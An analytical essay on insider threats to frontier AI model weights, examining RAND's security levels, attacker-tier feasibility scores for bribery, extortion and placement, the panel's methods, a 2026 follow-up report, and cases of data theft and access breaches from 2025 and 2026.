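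Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Those two groups make up OC3, so the new level is aimed at roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. How close it comes to SL3 depends above all on whether authorized staff can still read the weights directly. The analysis also criticizes the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

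An August 2025 safety and security framework on the website of METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, requires insider-threat measures and limits on unmonitored internal access to unreleased weights. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption is sensible with regard to theft, since an insider would gain little by stealing a model when anyone can download a better one.

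## Which attackers the report says can succeed

How much protection a developer needs against insiders depends partly on which attackers could recruit or place one. RAND answers this with its feasibility scores. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND scores the five human-intelligence vectors as follows:

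| Tier | Bribes and cooperation | Extortion | Placement | Organizational leverage | Approved access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OC4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OC5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Amateurs and lone professionals score 1 on every human-intelligence vector. At OC3, bribery and extortion rise from 1 to 4, and none of the other 36 vectors rises by three points between neighboring tiers. Placement and organizational leverage stay at 1 until OC4, where they reach 3. At OC5, every human-intelligence vector scores 5. Running unauthorized code is the only other category in which every vector scores 5 at that tier.

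RAND says a company should start defending against a type of attack at the first security level whose matching attacker tier scores above 1 for that attack. By this rule, defences against bribery, extortion and approved access should start at SL3, and defences against placement and organizational leverage at SL4.

Weak attackers score low even though RAND notes that even a minor criminal can find an employee's home and threaten them. Making a threat is easier than getting something useful from it, and an OC1 attacker has only a few days and $1,000. Social engineering scores 3 for OC1, 4 for OC2 and 5 from OC3 upward, so RAND considers an OC1 attacker far more likely to fool an employee than to recruit one.

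### What a score measures

RAND gave its experts a definition of success so that they would all answer the same question. A score estimates the chance that the target has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker would do so despite the cost and risk if stealing the weights required it. A low score can therefore reflect reluctance as well as inability. For example, a criminal group might be able to coach a job candidate but be unwilling to wait for the company to hire them.

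RAND assumes that the target is an average technology company at SL1, with only widely available security. If a vector involves overcoming a particular defence, RAND assumes that the target has that defence too.

RAND is less consistent about which attacker in a tier it is scoring. A note under the table describes "a single arbitrary actor" from the tier, which conflicts with scoring the most capable one. The difference is large in OC3, where a criminal group with $1 million is well placed to bribe someone and an aggrieved engineer probably is not. The bribery score of 4 makes sense for the group, but a company can learn little from it about the engineer.

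RAND does not estimate how likely an employee who decides to steal the weights is to succeed. The closest scores, from other categories, are for OC3: 5 for expanding illegitimate access, 4 for planting portable devices, 3 for using less secure copies, and 2 for using alternative access routes. Each of these scores may describe outside hackers rather than an employee.

The report also counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker get the weights, even if other attacks must follow. RAND's example of a failure is running code on a random company device with no useful permissions.

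Suppose a criminal group has a 70 percent chance of bribing an engineer who can open the weights, and then a 30 percent chance (an invented figure) of getting the file out unnoticed. The chance of theft is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percent. So a score of 4 for bribery doesn't mean that most bribery operations end with stolen weights.

For these reasons, the scores are not estimates for a well-defended laboratory. A laboratory that lets staff work with weights only through a restrictive interface limits what a bribed engineer can deliver, and RAND does not rescore the vectors for companies at SL2 and above. By definition, an SL3 system can "likely thwart" an OC3 operation, so the overall chance of theft should be well below that at an SL1 company, but the definition does not give a figure.

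The security level probably matters less to the first step of recruiting an insider, because strong encryption does not make an engineer less resentful or less afraid for their family. A famous laboratory may also attract more determined attackers than the average technology company.

### What happens when attackers try again

Each score covers one operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten attempts with a 10 percent chance each, that is about 65 percent.

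A score of 1 covers both a 2 percent and a 20 percent chance of success per attempt. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 18 percent in the first case and about 89 percent in the second. RAND describes vectors that score 1 as "likely infeasible", which fits the 2 percent case much better than the 20 percent case. A company that expects many weak attackers therefore has reason to start some defences earlier than RAND's rule suggests.

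Placement suits repeated attempts because a state can send the same well-prepared people to several companies. If it tried five companies with a 50 percent chance at each, the middle of the band for OC4, it would have about a 97 percent chance of getting someone into at least one.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. One employee who reports an approach can alert colleagues, which lowers the next attempt's chance of success. A candidate with a flaw in their invented history may fail everywhere for the same reason. Attackers also learn from failure, which can raise their chance of success on later attempts. The formula is useful for seeing how quickly small risks can add up, but the 97 percent is not a forecast.

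### The experts behind the scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four more were independent AI experts who had worked at such organizations. Six were government national security personnel who specialized in information security, and six came from the information security industry. Only two were insider-threat experts. (The report's conclusion mentions 31 interviewees, but its breakdown adds up to 32.)

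The experts estimated feasibility, then commented on draft scores, then discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but an expert who didn't comment on a score, such as the one for extortion, may have agreed with it or may have known little about the subject.

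Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls each score a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. RAND also disregarded opinions that evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a tier could not carry out an attack when several cases showed that it had. This is sensible, but it may push scores up slightly, because one known success can refute a claim that an attack is impossible, while hardly any public evidence could refute an estimate that is too high.

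The experts' opinions varied widely on human intelligence, physical attacks and supply chains, and much less on digital attacks. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores for state recruitment and placement are among the least settled in the table. The 3 for placement at OC4 could come from experts who all thought the chance was about even, or from a split between some who thought it very likely and others who thought it very unlikely. These two cases would call for different plans, but readers cannot tell from the published score which one applies.

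The experts still generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. This is compatible with their disagreement about how often a particular kind of operation works, especially since insiders matter to many attack vectors outside human intelligence.

RAND suspects its assessments may be too low. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. But failed recruitments often stay secret too, as when an employee ignores an odd message and tells nobody. The public record is missing both successes and failures, so it cannot show how often recruitment works.

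### Whether anyone can stop the top tier

Experts disagreed most about the defences needed against states. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND judged in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". The report left out measures that needed novel research, but companies would still have to develop many of the others, probably with help from the national security community. It also defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at those levels can "likely thwart" the matching attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. All five human-intelligence vectors score 5 at OC5, so there was no matching defence against the attackers best able to recruit insiders.

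The position in December 2026 looks similar. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of internal models, also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

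Readers can learn little about insider risk from an overall rating of this kind. Faisal explains SL3 as protection against cybercriminals and other groups without state backing, and does not mention employees, although RAND makes reducing insider risk a key goal of that level. A company "just below" SL3 might have strong defences against hackers and still let too many researchers copy the weights.

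According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories and national security leaders, are developing a technical roadmap and a standard for SL5 that cover insider security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program, with personnel security as one of five areas of work, to give the United States the option of SL5 protection if that becomes strategically important. Some planners hope to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, which means starting now on facilities and hardware that take years to prepare.

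### A different result in 2026

RAND's July 20, 2026 follow-up on algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, seems at first to contradict the 2024 report's low scores for weak attackers. In the summary, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that participants rated human-intelligence threats and other risks outside cybersecurity as highly feasible at every tier from OC1 to OC5. In 2024, all five human-intelligence vectors scored 1 for both OC1 and OC2.

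This is partly because the category has grown. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add seduction, risks from former employees, and elicitation (drawing secrets out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation), and they drop organizationally approved access. Their examples of vectors that even an OC1 attacker could use include former employees and social engineering, but not bribery, extortion or placement.

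The secrets are also easier to take than the weights. A researcher can give away a valuable idea over dinner without noticing, and an amateur at the table can understand it. Nobody can give away terabytes of weights in conversation. A careless remark might help a weight thief, for example by revealing who can approve a copy, but the thief would still need to get the file.

The 2024 and 2026 ratings also measure different things. In 2024, RAND asked for probabilities of success. For the 2026 report, participants answered yes or no to whether each vector was feasible, and RAND aggregated the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. Suppose 18 of 20 people say an amateur could feasibly get a secret from a former employee, but each thinks a given attempt has a 30 percent chance of success. A score based on the share of yes answers would be very high, while the 2024 scale would give a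 2.

The scores also can't be compared vector by vector. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to Appendix D for the full results, but that appendix is about compartmentalization (dividing secrets among separate groups), and their list of tables contains no table of scores. The May 2025 workshop had 20 participants, half of whom took part asynchronously. Three had expertise in human-intelligence attacks, which is a small number but a larger share than in 2024.

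The change does not come from a new definition of the attackers, since the 2026 report keeps OC3 as it was, insiders included. (The codebook that RAND used to analyze the discussions describes OC3 more loosely, as targeted attacks and persistent actors, and does not mention insiders.)

The follow-up therefore gives little reason to raise the 2024 scores for bribery or extortion by amateurs. But it gives more reason to take insiders seriously, because participants overwhelmingly agreed that insider threats and human-intelligence operations are primary risks to algorithmic insights.

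### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Recent cases can show that an attack is possible and what it yielded, but they can't confirm an estimate of how likely such an attack is to succeed, because nobody counts how often employees turn down attempts to recruit them.

The clearest example of bribery comes from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid overseas support staff to copy customer records and had then demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet. The case matches bribes and cooperation by an OC3 attacker, which RAND scores 4. But the criminals wanted customer data, which support staff needed for their work. A thief who bribed an AI company's support staff would usually still be several steps away from the model weights.

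CrowdStrike, a security company, confirmed in November 2025 that it had fired an employee for sharing pictures of their computer screen with outsiders. If a criminal group recruited this person, the case also belongs under bribes and cooperation at OC3. CrowdStrike said nobody had compromised its systems. By RAND's standard, such pictures would count as a success only if they helped the attacker get closer to the target. Taking pictures of a screen is not a practical way to remove model weights.

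North Korea's remote workers are a harder test for the scores because placing them seems to have cost little. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that North Koreans using stolen or false identities had found remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. The main purpose was to earn money for North Korea's government, but in one case conspirators also took export-controlled data from a defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The state's involvement suggests OC4, where placement scores 3, but many of the individual placements probably needed far less than an OC4 budget.

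These workers differ from the agents RAND considers, who prepare for sensitive roles and gain extensive access. An ordinary remote programming job is easier to get and usually gives less access. The scheme still shows how a state with a modest chance of success at each company can compensate by applying to many. The Justice Department reported no theft of frontier model weights.

Two other cases involve staff accused of using their own access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the risk from former employees with the February 2025 indictment of a Chinese national who uploaded a large American technology company's information and left to start a company. They do not name him, but the description matches Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

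Ding took documents about Google's AI chips and data-center software, not model weights. He copied the material into a notes application, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This method would not work for a file of several terabytes. Ding fits the insider part of OC3, but he used his own access, so none of the five human-intelligence scores measures his chance of success.

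The same is true of the former engineer whom xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in August 2025. The company alleged that the engineer had copied confidential files to a personal device before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI described the files as trade secrets about its AI technology but did not publicly claim that it had lost a copy of Grok's weights. If the allegations are true, the engineer was another insider acting alone at OC3.

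*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview, a model on limited release, through access that Anthropic had provided to a contractor. RAND's closest attack vector is vendors with access to information, which scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. The commentary describes access to the model rather than theft of its weights. Anthropic can revoke a user's access, but it cannot recall weights that have been copied.
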